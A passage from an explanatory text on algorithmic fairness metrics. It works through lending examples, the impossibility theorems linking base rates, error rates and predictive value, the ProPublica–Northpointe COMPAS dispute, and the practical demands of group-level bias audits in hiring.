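The lender satisfies equalized odds exactly, and therefore equal opportunity as well, but it fails demographic parity and predictive parity.

### Approval rates and the four-fifths rule

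Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires

Pr(approved | group A) = Pr(approved | group B)

It is meant to detect when a group is being shut out of loans, whatever the cause. An auditor can use it when nobody knows who would have repaid, or when past discrimination has distorted the repayment records. Auditors often report the gap as a ratio, which in town three is 38/56 = 0.68.

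The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) states the four-fifths rule in hiring guidelines that date from 1978. If an employer selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of "adverse impact". A ratio of 0.68 would fall below this threshold, but the guidelines cover jobs, not loans.

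Under the guidelines, 0.8 is not a strict limit. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged members of the group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive made the pool of candidates unusual. An employer can also defend a test that has an adverse impact by showing that it is a valid measure of suitability for the job. Employers should keep records by sex, race and ethnic group. If an employer has not kept these records and a group is underrepresented in its workforce, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

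A program that only compares a ratio with 0.8 leaves out most of this. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for turning one part of discrimination law into a general fairness metric and building it into popular software.

The EEOC may withdraw the guidelines. In 2026 it put their withdrawal on its regulatory agenda, which the National Law Review describes as a statement of intent and not a change in the law. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

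A ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or rejections. If a lender approved 99% of group A and 95% of group B, the ratio of approval rates would be 0.96, which is close to parity, but people in group B would be five times as likely to be rejected.

Equal approval rates can even be part of a plan to discriminate. Dwork and colleagues describe a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which someone deliberately selects unqualified members of a group to justify rejecting the group later. In town three, the lender could raise its approvals in group B to 560 by lending to another 180 people who would default. The ratio of approval rates would be 1.0, but 57% of its loans to group B would default, compared with 14% in group A, and the lender could cite those losses as a reason to leave the market.

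Approval rates also omit people who never apply. If the lender's staff talked 321 of the 620 unsuccessful applicants in group B out of applying, the lender would approve 380 of the remaining 679, or 56%. This would match the rate in group A without making anyone in group B better off.

### Errors among people who would repay or default

Equal opportunity requires

Pr(approved | would repay, group A) = Pr(approved | would repay, group B)

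Equal opportunity requires that applicants who would repay a loan be approved at the same rate in each group. It is meant to detect when reliable borrowers in one group have a harder time getting a loan. Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among applicants who would default, so it also detects a lender that screens one group carefully and the other carelessly. Both measures need true outcomes for all applicants, which are hard to obtain for those the lender rejected.

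Hardt and colleagues compared how much these measures would cost a lender, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 with race as the protected attribute. They assumed that a loan is profitable when the borrower's risk of default is below 18%, and calculated the most profitable lending policy under each measure.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
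| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, a single cutoff made Black people much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people, while demographic parity made them more likely to qualify. Three of the rules require different cutoffs for different races, which a US lender could not lawfully use, so the figures show only what each rule would cost.

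Equalized odds costs the lender more than equal opportunity because the credit scores were more accurate for white people than for the other groups. Under equalized odds, the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group whose scores are least accurate.

A lender can therefore satisfy equalized odds by treating one group worse without helping the other. In town one, the true and false positive rates were 90% and 30% in group A, and 70% and 50% in group B. Suppose the lender randomly picked 160 of group A's 600 approved applicants and 160 of its 400 rejected applicants, and swapped their decisions. On average, group A's rates would then be 70% and 50% too. The lender would pass the test, but it would still turn down 150 reliable people in group B. Hardt and colleagues see the lender's financial loss as a useful incentive to improve its predictions for the group it misjudges.

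Equal opportunity and equalized odds also depend on an accurate record of outcomes. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a city that uses arrest records to predict crime. Some neighbourhoods have more arrests because they have more police, not because their residents break the law more often. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 200 of 1,000 residents break the law, but the police arrest 100 of them in one and 50 in the other. A model that flags 80% of the people with arrest records in each neighbourhood, and nobody else, satisfies equalized odds if arrests count as the true outcome. But it flags 80 of the 200 offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and only 40 of the 200 in the other.

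### Repayment among approved applicants

Predictive parity requires

Pr(repays | approved, group A) = Pr(repays | approved, group B)

Comparing repayment rates among approved applicants can reveal that a lender holds the groups to different standards. If approved applicants in group B repaid more often than those in group A, the lender might be turning down everyone in group B except the safest borrowers. In town three, approved applicants in group A repay more often. The figures are 480 of 560 in group A and 240 of 380 in group B, so a loan to someone in group B is more than twice as likely to end in default.

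This measure is convenient for a lender, which already knows whether its own borrowers repaid. Some definitions also require that rejected applicants in each group would have repaid at equal rates. In town three, 27.3% of those rejected in group A would have repaid, compared with 9.7% in group B, but the lender would not normally know this.

The basic measure ignores rejected applicants, so a lender can satisfy it by rejecting almost everyone in a group. If the lender in town three approved only 35 people in group B and 30 of them repaid, the repayment rate would be 85.7% in both groups. But the lender would have rejected 270 of the 300 people in group B who would repay.

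### What a score means in each group

Calibration within groups concerns the score behind the decision. It requires

Pr(repays | score = t, group A) = Pr(repays | score = t, group B)

for every score t. The aim is to detect a score that understates one group's chance of repaying. In practice auditors need to group scores into bands, because few people share exactly the same score. The following scores are consistent with the decisions in town three, where the cutoff is 50.

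| Score | Share who would repay, both groups | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | 90% | 480 | 40 |
| 50–59 | 60% | 80 | 340 |
| 40–49 | 30% | 400 | 200 |
| Below 40 | 0% | 40 | 420 |

The score is calibrated across these bands because people in the same band are equally likely to repay regardless of group. Predictive parity still fails because most approved applicants in group A are in the top band, while most in group B are just above the cutoff. Hardt and colleagues make the general point that a calibrated score does not guarantee equal repayment rates between groups among people above a cutoff.

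Equalized odds also holds only at this cutoff. If the lender raised it to 60, it would approve 72% of the people in group A who would repay (432 of 600) but only 12% of those in group B (36 of 300). An auditor who tested only the current decisions would not know how much the result depends on the cutoff.

A stricter form of calibration applies to scores that are probabilities. Of the people who receive a score of 30%, for example, 30% must repay. A lender can meet this standard while judging people only by their group. If it ignored income and history and gave everyone in group A a score of 60% and everyone in group B a score of 30%, both scores would match the groups' repayment rates. With a cutoff of 50%, it would approve everyone in group A and reject everyone in group B, including the 300 people who would repay.

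### Why overall accuracy hides gaps

The lender in town three makes the right decision for 80% of applicants in each group. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) defines equal accuracy as one of several measures of group fairness, but this measure counts refusing someone who would repay and approving someone who would default as equivalent mistakes. Suppose half of each group would repay. A lender could approve all of the repayers and 40% of the defaulters in group A, but only 60% of the repayers and none of the defaulters in group B. Its accuracy would be 80% in both groups, although every mistake in group A would favour the applicant and every mistake in group B would go against the applicant.

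An auditor learns even less from a single accuracy figure for all applicants. Ferrara observes that a model can be highly accurate on average while systematically discriminating against a subgroup. Suppose 100 people from a third group, group C, apply in town three. Fifty of them would repay, but the lender rejects all 100. It is right about 1,600 of the first 2,000 applicants and 50 of the new ones, so its overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 78.6%. An auditor could not tell from that figure that reliable borrowers in group C have no chance of a loan.

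The reason is that overall accuracy is an average weighted by group size:

overall accuracy = Σ (group's share of applicants) × (accuracy in that group)

Group C makes up less than 5% of applicants, so even a 30-point shortfall in its accuracy lowers the lender's overall accuracy by only 1.4 points. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender interested only in profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to assess a small group. An auditor has to calculate each measure separately for the group to see the shortfall.

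### Two lenders that no group measure can tell apart

All the measures so far use only group membership, outcomes and the lender's scores or decisions. Hardt and colleagues use two situations to prove that such measures cannot detect some important differences.

Hardt and colleagues describe two lenders. The first has a good indicator of repayment, such as financial activity, but improves its predictions by adding an input that stands in for group membership, such as the profession of a great-great-grandfather. The second uses only income, which directly predicts repayment but happens to be higher in one group. Many people would object to the first lender's score but not the second's. Yet Hardt and colleagues construct versions of the two situations in which groups, outcomes and scores have exactly the same joint distribution, so every measure above must give the same result for both lenders.

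A local explanation could help here because it would identify the input, but someone would still have to decide why an ancestor's profession is an unacceptable reason and income an acceptable one. Hardt and colleagues note that access to the inputs adds little unless one interprets them or makes causal assumptions. They therefore regard their measures as a way to find problems that need further investigation, not as proof of fairness or unfairness.

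### Individual fairness needs a measure of similarity

Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly. It needs no group statistics, but it depends on how similarity is measured. In a hiring example, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) suggests comparing applicants' education and job experience, which requires deciding how many years of experience count as much as a degree.

Even with an agreed measure, an audit would be difficult because the condition applies to every pair of people, and the 2,000 applicants in town three form almost two million pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that sampling cannot guarantee that the condition holds throughout a population.

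LIME and counterfactual methods both calculate distances between cases, but these can't serve as the similarity measure d because they compare only the model's inputs, which leave out loans repaid abroad. Attributions can't supply d either, because they show how much weight the lender gives to a difference in credit history, not how much that difference ought to matter.

Treating similar people alike can also be a way to exclude a group. Dwork and colleagues consider an advertiser who wants to avoid a minority. Suppose the minority makes up 100 of 1,000 people, and 90 of them have low credit scores, as do 90 of the other 900. The advertiser shows a hostile message to everyone with a low score. All 180 receive the same treatment, which satisfies individual fairness, but the message drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else.

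### Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model

Kusner and colleagues propose that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Formally, they require

Pr(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = Pr(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

for every decision y and every other group a′. Here x and a are the person's actual characteristics and group, and Ŷ(a′) is the decision the person would have received as a member of group a′. To calculate it, an auditor needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how group membership and unobserved background factors produce things like income.

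Suppose the applicant with an income of 30,000 and four years of credit history belongs to group B. Suppose also that, according to the causal model, employer discrimination lowers incomes in group B by 10,000 and does not affect credit history. The calculation has three steps.

1. Use the applicant's actual record to infer the background factors, such as skills and working hours, that led to an income of 30,000 in group B.
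2. Change the applicant's group to A and leave the background factors alone.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the group. Income becomes 40,000 and the score rises from 46 to 56, so the lender approves the loan.

The decision changes, so it was not counterfactually fair. But a different causal model could attribute the income gap among applicants to the lender's advertising, which may have reached well-paid people in group A and badly paid people in group B. Under that model, changing the applicant's group would change neither the income of 30,000 nor the decision. The same records can fit both models. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) states that the definition holds only relative to a causal model assumed to be true. A developer also needs data on inputs, groups and outcomes to build a counterfactually fair predictor, according to *Causal Reasoning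 for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018).

A counterfactual explanation shows that 4,000 more in income would have changed the lender's decision, but not whether the applicant would have earned more as a member of group A. The SHAP values are also the same under both causal models.

Explanations can also mislead about which of two formulas is fair. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone would overcharge people of that race. In a simple linear version, adding race to the formula corrects this and makes the prices counterfactually fair. But an explanation of the fair formula would list race as a factor, while an explanation of the unfair one would mention only car colour.

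Equalized odds always permits a lender that predicts repayment perfectly, and Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage of the measure. Kusner and colleagues, however, would call that lender's decisions unfair if group membership affects who defaults, for instance because prejudiced employers keep some people out of work. They want the lender to base its predictions on factors that group membership does not influence.

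Counterfactual fairness does not require accurate predictions. A lender that approved loans at random would satisfy it under any causal model, even though it would reject some people with perfect repayment records and lend to some who could not afford the debt.

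## Why fairness measures conflict

In town three, the lender satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity. No lending policy except refusing everyone could satisfy all three there, because 60% of group A would repay but only 30% of group B would. Even a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would approve group A at twice the rate of group B.

### The arithmetic behind the conflict

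The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who repay. An identity relates it to the base rate p, the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). A group has N applicants.

1. Of these, pN would repay, and the lender approves TPR × pN of them.
2. The other (1 − p)N would default, and the lender approves FPR × (1 − p)N of them.
3. Among approved applicants there are (1 − PPV)/PPV defaulters for every repayer, so FPR × (1 − p)N = (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR × pN.

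Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to study predictions of reoffending. The first factor in the identity is the odds that a member of the group repays. For group A in town three, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 20%, which matches the group's actual false positive rate.

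If a regulator required the lender to match group A's PPV (85.7%) and true positive rate (80%) in group B, the false positive rate in group B would have to be 5.7%. This is group B's odds of repayment (0.3/0.7, or about 0.43) × 1/6 × 0.8. The lender would make 280 loans in group B and 560 in group A. An applicant who would default would be 3.5 times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B, which is the ratio between the two groups' odds of repayment.

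If the regulator asked for equal approval rates instead, the lender would have to make 560 loans in group B. Only 300 people there would repay, so at least 260 loans would go to people who would default.

| | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A now | 480 of 600 | 80 of 400 | 80% | 20% | 85.7% |
| Group B now | 240 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 80% | 20% | 63.2% |
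| Group B with A's TPR and PPV | 240 of 300 | 40 of 700 | 80% | 5.7% | 85.7% |
| Group B with A's approval rate, at best | 300 of 300 | 260 of 700 | 100% | 37.1% | 53.6% |

The lender cannot give group B the same PPV and false positive rate as group A. It would have to approve 140 defaulters and 840 repayers in group B, which has only 300 repayers. To equalize these two measures, it would have to change its decisions in group A as well.

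The identity shows which combinations are consistent, but the lender may not be able to achieve them. To lower group B's false positive rate to 5.7% without turning down more repayers, the lender would need much better predictions than its current scores provide.

A similar calculation links equalized odds to demographic parity, a pair of measures that *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, then

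approval rate in A − approval rate in B = (p in A − p in B) × (TPR − FPR)

In town three, the gap is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. When base rates are unequal, the gap closes only if the lender approves people who would default at the same rate as people who would repay.

### Two impossibility theorems

Chouldechova's result is about yes-or-no predictions. If two groups have different base rates and a prediction has the same PPV in both, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. (The false negative rate is 1 − TPR.)

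People usually name two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all the measures but do not guarantee it. In town one, half of each group would repay, but the lender's error rates still differ.

The identity also allows a less familiar exception, in which prediction is imperfect. If the lender in town three approved half of the repayers in each group and no defaulters, the PPV would be 100%, the true positive rate 50% and the false positive rate zero in both groups. The lender would refuse 450 people who would repay, but it would have to be certain about everyone it approved, which is hardly more realistic than perfect prediction.

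Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that express probabilities. Put in terms of loans, their three conditions are:

- **calibration within groups:** in each group, 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 repay, and likewise for every other score
- **balance for the positive class:** people who would repay have the same average score in both groups
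- **balance for the negative class:** people who would default have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who would repay. Let x be the average score of people who would default and y the average score of people who would repay. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so in town three

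400x + 600y = 600 (group A)

700x + 300y = 300 (group B)

The first equation gives x = 1.5 × (1 − y) and the second gives x = 0.43 × (1 − y). Both can be true only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and many values of x and y would satisfy them.

The theorem concerns average scores, so it does not rule out calibration with equal error rates at a particular cutoff. Town three has both, with calibrated score bands and equal error rates at the cutoff of 50. If each band's repayment rate is used as its score, people who would repay average 0.76 in group A and 0.58 in group B, and people who would default average 0.37 in group A and 0.18 in group B.

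Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) extended these results in *An impossibility theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalized Odds*. They replaced calibration with a weaker condition, that the gap between two groups' average scores should match the gap between their base rates, and found that it still conflicts with equalized odds outside trivial cases. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* reports that Pleiss et al. (2017) showed that a calibrated score can satisfy one error-rate constraint but not two.

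In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) consider three families of fairness measures. The first requires two groups to have the same score distribution overall, the second requires the same score distribution among people with the same outcome, and the third requires equal outcomes among people with the same score. When the groups' base rates differ, no useful score can satisfy any two of the three unless it predicts perfectly. They also prove that no finite checklist of measures can certify fairness, even when base rates are equal, because if the two groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will reveal a difference.

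In this second theorem, almost any function of the inputs counts as a "criterion", so the result is less alarming than it sounds. For example, a criterion would be violated if slightly more people in group A had exactly nine years of credit history, though few people would call that unfair. An auditor still has to decide which differences matter.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both theorems were partly responses to a public argument about COMPAS, the tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher risk, which is what "positive" means in this example.

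| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: arrested again | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate: higher risk, among those not arrested again | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: low risk, among those arrested again | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| PPV: arrested again, among those labelled higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

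ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have been labelled low risk.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool was unbiased because a higher-risk label was about equally accurate for both races. The company said that unequal error rates naturally result from applying unbiased rules to groups with different score distributions. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the tool in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and accused ProPublica of faulty statistics. They tested calibration, a different criterion from Northpointe's, and according to Chouldechova they showed that COMPAS meets it.

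Both sides calculated correctly from the same eight counts. ProPublica divided the 805 black defendants wrongly labelled higher risk by all black defendants who were not arrested again. Northpointe's test divides the number of correct higher-risk labels by the number of people labelled higher risk. The first calculation matters to a defendant who will not reoffend, and the second matters to a judge who has just read a score. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly told ProPublica that such a tool might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

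The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of "higher risk" labels that turn out to be wrong. In its response to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45% of black "higher risk" defendants were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. Those figures are false positive rates, which measure how many of the defendants who were not arrested again had been labelled higher risk. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 37% of black and 41% of white defendants were not arrested again.

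The difference in base rates made some imbalance unavoidable but did not determine its size. If the PPV and the true positive rate had been equal across races, the identity implies that the false positive rate for black defendants would have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. One reason is that COMPAS flagged 72% of the black defendants who were arrested again, compared with 52% of the white ones.

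Northpointe also could not easily have removed the imbalance while keeping the PPV equal. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to match the white rate, with the PPV still equal, would have raised their false negative rate from 28% to around 70%. She also found that differences in criminal record did not fully explain the gap. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

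In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year dataset, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error inflates the PPVs and base rates in the table but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction.

### When near-equality is enough

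Few people would call a lender unfair because its true positive rate was 80% in one group and 79% in another. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect, so the practical question is how near these must be.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed each measure to differ between groups by a margin γ. For the false positive rate, the false negative rate and overall accuracy, they derived the share of all possible pairs of error rates that satisfy the three constraints:

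4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε²

where ε is the gap in base rates. With a margin of 5 points and a gap of 20, the share is 75%. This makes fairness look easier than it is, because the pairs include useless policies such as tossing a coin for every applicant.

The formula does not cover PPV, so Bell and colleagues used a computer search. With a 5-point margin, they found many combinations with nearly equal PPVs and error rates when base rates differed by less than 20 points. They found more of these combinations when predictions were more accurate.

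Town three shows why accuracy helps. If group A's rates stayed as they are, group B's PPV could not come within 5 points of group A's. Even with a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 15%, group B's PPV would be only 71%. But if the lender predicted better, it might approve 480 repayers and 20 defaulters in group A, and 240 repayers and 14 defaulters in group B. Despite the 30-point difference in base rates, both groups would then have a true positive rate of 80%, with similar false positive rates (5% in group A and 2% in group B) and similar PPVs (96% and 94%).

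Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for sets of people a model could select while keeping the measures nearly equal. They tried 32 combinations of an outcome and a sensitive attribute, and found suitable sets in all but three. They found a suitable set for every number of people selected in data on Taiwanese borrowers, where the risk of default differed between the sexes by 3.3 points. They found none in results from a Ukrainian German-language test, where the rate was 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils.

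However, the search used everyone's actual outcome. It shows that a fair selection exists, but a lender must find it from income and credit history before anyone has repaid. Bell and colleagues leave that problem open. They also show that comparing combined groups, such as black women and white men, can widen the largest gap in base rates but never narrow it, which leaves less room to satisfy several fairness measures at once.

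### Does fairness require every measure?

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) uses an imaginary case about coins to argue that at most one of these measures is a requirement of fairness. If he is right, a conflict between them need not be a moral dilemma.

Suppose everyone receives a coin marked with its chance of landing heads and then goes to one of two rooms at random. The coins land heads exactly as often as marked. A predictor predicts heads for every coin marked above 0.5.

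| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| Actual heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

The predictor uses the only relevant fact about each person and ignores the rooms, so it seems perfectly fair. Yet it satisfies only one of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, calibration within groups, even though the base rates are equal. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for a fair prediction, although violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

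The error rates differ because most people in room A are clear cases and everyone in room B is close to the cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) brought this problem, known as "infra-marginality", into the debate on algorithms. The same problem explains why raising the cutoff to 60 in town three would make the error rates unequal, even though the scores are calibrated. In the abstract of the talk *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel warns that forcing error rates to be equal can harm the groups it is meant to protect. He prefers to treat people with similar risks similarly.

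This gives auditors a reason to check calibration before they interpret a gap in error rates. In town one, applicants with a score of 46 are much more likely to repay if they are in group B than if they are in group A. That could not happen if the scores matched everyone's true chances of repayment, so the coin case does not excuse the lender there.

Hedden acknowledges that his example is unrealistic, since rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect how coins land. A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every system, but argues that his case does not carry over to most automated decisions today. One difference is that the marking on a coin gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a credit score is based on how other people with similar records behaved.

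*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) challenges the special status of calibration, which defenders justify by saying that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not others. In town three, 60% of the people in group B with scores of 50–59 would repay. Suppose half of them had repaid loans abroad, and that 80% of these and 40% of the others would repay. The score is calibrated for groups A and B, but the 60% figure is too low for the first half and too high for the second. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, since you can always define a group made up of the people it gets wrong. The argument also applies to other group measures when people use them to support claims about individuals.

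Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that nobody thinks a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfair, and doubts that algorithms should be judged differently. Calibration can also be easy to achieve. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, show that ordinary training often produces it without any attempt at fairness. A lender can be perfectly calibrated even if it scores people only by their group.

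Hedden argues persuasively that unequal error rates do not prove that a predictor is unfair. His argument leaves more room to criticize the lender, because he distinguishes predictions from the decisions people base on them, and a lending policy can be unfair even if it uses a fair estimate of risk.

Researchers also dispute whether individual and group fairness conflict. Binns (2020) argues that they do not conflict in principle, and that they appear to when people apply measures without asking what caused the inequality. If group B has lower incomes because of discrimination, for instance, a person could hold that two applicants with different incomes are alike in the respects that matter. That moral view would support both kinds of fairness.

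Fairness measures can conflict even after someone has defined which people count as similar. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) considers a requirement that approved applicants repay at equal rates across groups, and that rejected applicants would have too. The most profitable policy that meets this requirement treats people unfairly within every group but one. For example, the lender might have to reject someone with a 65% chance of repaying while approving someone in the same group with a 55% chance.

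### Base rates can be products of discrimination

The theorems take as given the base rates of whatever outcome the auditor has recorded. In the earlier example, the two neighbourhoods have equal crime but unequal policing, so their arrest rates differ and the measures would conflict if the auditor used arrest records.

The COMPAS figures have the same weakness, because they count arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics that put the share of crimes cleared by police at only 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more often, the 51% and 39% in ProPublica's data misstate the difference in offending, and nobody can correct the measures without knowing by how much.

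In other cases the records are accurate but reflect an injustice, such as prejudice among employers that leads more people in group B to default. The conflict between the measures is then real but not necessarily permanent. Sahlgren (2024), in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, argues that fairness can become feasible over time if people work together to remove the inequalities that affect such decisions. A reply, *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, gives feasibility an important but limited role, since an achievable goal may still be the wrong one.

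A lender cannot bring about that future sooner by editing its data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports an experiment in which Sariola et al. (2026) resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from an audit study.

### Choosing a measure

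The theorems make it unreasonable to demand both exactly equal PPVs and exactly equal error rates when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Finding one unequal measure therefore does not by itself show that the lender could have avoided all inequality. A complaint based on one measure also remains unanswered if the lender has only passed a test based on another.

The theorems do not excuse every gap. They are no defence for the lender in town one, because the base rates there are equal. Where base rates differ, the identity shows how much of a gap they account for, as it did with the ratios of 1.6 and 1.9 for COMPAS. The lender can also collect better information about the group it misjudges, which may narrow several gaps at once. Replacing the formula with a loan officer would not avoid the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies to human judgements too.

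The choice of fairness measure depends largely on what happens to people after the prediction. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which a higher-risk label lengthens a defendant's sentence by a fixed amount. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in punishment between black and white defendants is that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label added a year, the COMPAS figures would imply that black defendants in this group serve about two and a half months more on average. If the label led to an offer of support instead, a false positive would do much less harm, and people wrongly labelled low risk might have more reason to complain.

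For a lender, equal opportunity prioritizes applicants who would repay, while calibration matters more if loan officers read the scores. If past discrimination explains the difference in base rates, someone may reasonably want more equal approval rates. But in town three, at least 260 people in group B would then receive loans they would not repay, and defaulting could leave them worse off than being refused.

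In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that fairness measures are at best diagnostics and should never serve as constraints. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Equal error rates would not settle whether courts may detain people for crimes they have not committed, or whether defendants can challenge their scores. As diagnostics, the measures can still show where to look for problems.

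Even when used only as a diagnostic, the identity requires the base rate for each group. A real lender in town three would not know either rate, because it never finds out whether the 1,060 people it rejected would have repaid.

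## What a group-level bias audit needs: group labels, outcomes and sample sizes

An audit needs information that the lender's explanations don't contain. The auditor has to deal with missing repayment records, decide which decisions to count, and find out which group each applicant belongs to. Even complete records may cover too few people to reveal a real difference.

### Which people and which decision

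An audit's result can depend on which decisions the auditor combines. Pymetrics sold hiring software that scored job applicants on how they played online games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that the software had scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all of these applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

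US hiring guidelines apply to one job at a time, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still recommend women and men at the same overall rate.

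Records of applicants also leave out people who never applied. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulated 2,000 job seekers, with 63% of one gender and 23% of the other applying. They plotted how a model's predictions changed with experience, a way of explaining the model as a whole. A model trained on applicants gave a different curve from one trained on all job seekers. They warn that an auditor who does not know how people entered the data may miss unfairness at an earlier stage.

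The auditor also needs to test the cutoff the lender uses. In town three, raising it from 50 to 60 would lower the ratio of approval rates from 0.68 to 0.08, because 48% of group A and 4% of group B score that high.

People may then overrule the score. Suppose loan officers in town three interview some rejected applicants and approve 60 from group A and 10 from group B. The ratio of approval rates falls from 0.68 to 0.63, although the model has not changed.

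Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited how Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, shortlists candidates for employers. A staff member turns an employer's requirements into search terms, a commercial platform returns a list of profiles, and the staff member picks a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

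Women and men did about equally well overall. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 0.79 times the rate of men. The agency kept no record of the search terms or the profiles the platform left out, so it is hard to tell whether the software or the staff produced this gap. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but none appeared in the records.

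An audit's results also depend on the period it covers. The gap in shortlisting rates between women and men shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of 2017 would have been a poor guide to 2022.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

Organizations can collect group labels by asking people, but many people are never asked or do not answer. In the pymetrics data, 60% of applicants had no recorded race and 52% had no recorded gender. At Barcelona Activa, 24% of records lacked gender.

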